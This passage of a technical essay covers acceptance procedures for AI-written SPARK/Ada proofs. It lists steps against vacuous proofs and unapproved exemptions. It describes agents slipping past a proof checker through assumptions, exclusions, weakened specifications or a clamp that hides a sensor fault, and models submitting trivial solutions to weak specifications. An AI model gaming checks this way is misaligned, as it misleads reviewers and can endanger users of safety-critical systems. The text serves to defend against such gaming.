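1. **Freeze the specification.** Before work starts, a person approves the contracts, the types they use, and the project and configuration files. The acceptance program compares every submission with these. Someone must also have shown that the contracts can be satisfied.
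2. **List the permitted exemptions by location.** Each entry names the file, the subprogram, the kind of exemption and the reason, much as a MISRA deviation record does.
3. **Reject new exemptions.** The list of forbidden constructs includes assumptions, justifications, excluded or unmarked code, imported subprograms and suppressed warnings. The search should parse the code, because Ada ignores capitalisation and line breaks and a plain text search could miss `PRAGMA assume`.
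4. **Count the results separately.** GNATprove analyses the whole project from scratch. The report gives the numbers of proved checks, justified checks, assumptions and unanalysed subprograms, and confirms that every required subprogram was analysed. An unexplained drop in the number of checks fails the submission.
5. **Test for vacuous proofs.** On a copy of the code, the program inserts `pragma Assert (False)` at a place that execution can reach. If GNATprove proves it, the facts before it contradict each other.
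6. **Keep run-time checks at the boundary.** They stay on in unanalysed code, and the tests also run with all contracts and assumptions checked.
7. **Send every change of boundary to a person.** The reviewer sees the requested exemption, the reason and a log of rejected attempts.

Step 5 would have exposed the vacuous proof in the glider's GPS code, because GNATprove would have "proved" the inserted `Assert (False)`. The program has to insert these assertions one at a time, since a failed one would make every later one succeed.

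### One submission in three versions

Suppose an agent has to write a function that turns a raw sensor reading into a valve setting. The frozen specification is:

```ada
function Valve_For (Raw : Integer) return Natural;
```

The only permitted exemption is the body that reads the sensor. The agent's first version assumes that the reading is in range:

```ada
function Valve_For (Raw : Integer) return Natural is
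begin
   pragma Assume (Raw in 0 .. 4095, "12-bit converter");
   return Opening (Raw * 100 / 4095);
end Valve_For;
```

GNATprove proves the overflow and index checks, but step 3 rejects the submission because the assumption is not on the list. The agent then removes the assumption and adds the precondition `Raw in 0 .. 4095` to the specification, but step 1 rejects this version. The precondition might be a good idea, since GNATprove would then check every SPARK caller, but it changes what callers must guarantee, so a person should decide.

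The third version clamps the reading:

```ada
function Valve_For (Raw : Integer) return Natural is
   Used : constant Integer :=
     Integer'Max (0, Integer'Min (Raw, 4095));
begin
   return Opening (Used * 100 / 4095);
end Valve_For;
```

The specification is unchanged and there are no new exemptions. GNATprove analyses the function and proves every check without any manual justifications. It cannot prove an inserted `Assert (False)`, so the proof is not vacuous. The tests pass and the boundary has not moved, so no reviewer has to look at the code. But if a cable breaks and the driver returns −1, the function selects the setting for an empty tank.

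A better contract would have prevented this:

```ada
function Valve_For (Raw : Integer) return Natural
  with Post => (if Raw not in 0 .. 4095
                then Valve_For'Result = Safe_Opening);
```

GNATprove now rejects the clamp, unless the table contains the safe setting at both ends. A function that always returns `Safe_Opening` would still pass. To exclude that too, the contract would have to give the formula for normal readings, which is almost the whole function.

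The procedure treats the five routes past a check very differently:

| Route | Steps that block it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the code | 2, 3, 4 | A fault inside a permitted body that no test triggers |
| Assume the fact | 2, 3, 5, 6 | A permitted assumption that later becomes false |
| Justify the message | 2, 3, 4 | A wrong justification that convinces the reviewer |
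| Rewrite the line | None directly | Clamps and other ordinary code that the contract allows |
| Weaken the specification | 1 | A contract that was too weak when someone approved it |

A weak specification is still weak after it is frozen. Bursuc and colleagues inspected accepted Dafny programs and found that models gave trivial solutions where the specification was weak. The researchers considered those solutions correct. The remedy is to test the specification before freezing it, for example by asking a second model to satisfy it with a useless program, as AlphaVerus did.

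The Ariane 5 assumption would also have passed if someone had copied Ariane 4's list of exemptions without reviewing it. The list therefore has to name the system for which each reason holds, and a new system should start with an empty list.

### Whether a checker's approval is enough

Supporters of AI-written proofs argue that it does not matter who or what wrote the code if a sound checker has accepted it. In the best version of this argument, people still review the contracts and the boundary, and the checker verifies the rest.

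In *Fourteen proven cores*, for example, a model small enough to run on a local computer wrote SPARK versions of routines from five Canadian government libraries and of Debian's rules for ordering software versions. GNATprove proved all 232 obligations, with none justified. Anyone can repeat the proof with a four-line project file, without trusting the model or the person who ran it. The Debian routines follow the written policy instead of the existing C code, so they avoid the problem in OpenUxAS, where the agent copied faults from the original.

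Reviewing a contract instead of the code can save a lot of work when the contract is much shorter. A contract for a sorting routine can require the result to be in order and contain the same elements, whatever algorithm the model uses. The saving is much smaller for a routine like `Valve_For`, whose full contract is nearly as long as its body.

The reply is that a model optimised for acceptance will concentrate its errors in whatever the checker does not cover. This can happen without further training, simply because the model keeps trying until something passes. Let *h* be the chance that one attempt is a genuine solution, and *e* the chance that it is a bad solution that the procedure wrongly accepts. If the attempts are independent and the project takes the first one that passes, the share of accepted solutions that are bad is

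*e* / (*h* + *e*).

With *e* at 0.5% and *h* at 50%, about 1% of accepted solutions are bad. If the task is so hard that *h* is also 0.5%, half are bad. If the task is impossible, every accepted solution is bad, and an agent with 100 attempts has a 39% chance of getting a bad solution accepted. The same procedure is therefore much less trustworthy on hard tasks than on easy ones. This is why the reviewer gets the log of rejected attempts in step 7. The third version of `Valve_For`, for example, deserves a closer look because two others failed before it. An even better rule would require a review whenever a submission passes after several failures, even if the boundary has not changed.

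Training makes this worse, because it can raise *e* itself. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* presents benchmarks' influence on what leading AI companies optimise for as an advantage. The same influence can also lead companies to optimise for a benchmark's gaps.

A checker's approval is strong evidence that analysed code meets its contracts if people have set the contracts and the boundary between analysed and excluded code. If the same model writes the contracts, chooses what to exclude and proves the rest, the approval mainly shows that its contracts, exclusions and proofs are consistent with each other. The claim that people need to review only contracts and boundaries is therefore reasonable, but that review matters more than it did for human-written code.

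### The cost of bans and false rejections

Secunet rejected a blanket ban on `SPARK_Mode => Off` as unworkable. Requiring a perfect count can put pressure on developers to leave difficult code outside SPARK. adacovex aims for "0 unproved, 0 justified", and its developers excluded 13 difficult functions to keep both counts at zero. Limiting where exemptions may occur reduces this pressure, because an exemption that a person has approved does not count as a failure.

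Provers also reject correct code. In *A benchmark for SPARK proof work*, one of the translated tasks was to calculate the running product of an array. After the programmer gave three models of very different sizes the correct loop invariant, all three wrote the correct algorithm, but GNATprove could not prove it. Eight of nine leading models had solved the task in Dafny, and none in Verus or Lean. The programmer attributes this to Dafny's integers, which have no upper limit, so the product cannot overflow. This does not fully explain the failures in Lean, whose ordinary integers have no limit either.

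The programmer recommends giving the model a known correct answer when every attempt at a task fails. If the harness still rejects the result, the problem is in the task or the prover. A project writing new software has no such answer, so a person has to decide whether to simplify the code, prove the missing step with another tool or add an exemption to the list.

Some rejections have simple causes. In the SPARK benchmark, a 30-billion-parameter model at first solved none of the 26 tasks, although it wrote a sound loop invariant for 22 of them. Every failure came from the same missing array initialisation. With a short description of the right technique, improved over several rounds, the model solved 25. The programmer warns that some of that advice came from earlier work and that the task set had defects. Still, a project that had granted exemptions after the first result would have approved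 26 unnecessary ones.

When an agent can keep trying, a false rejection can also lead it to a less visible workaround. In `Valve_For`, rejecting a visible assumption led the agent to use a clamp that is harder to notice. An acceptance program should therefore also let an agent finish by leaving the check open, explaining why the proof failed and asking for an exemption. The model given the impossible Dafny task did not have that option.
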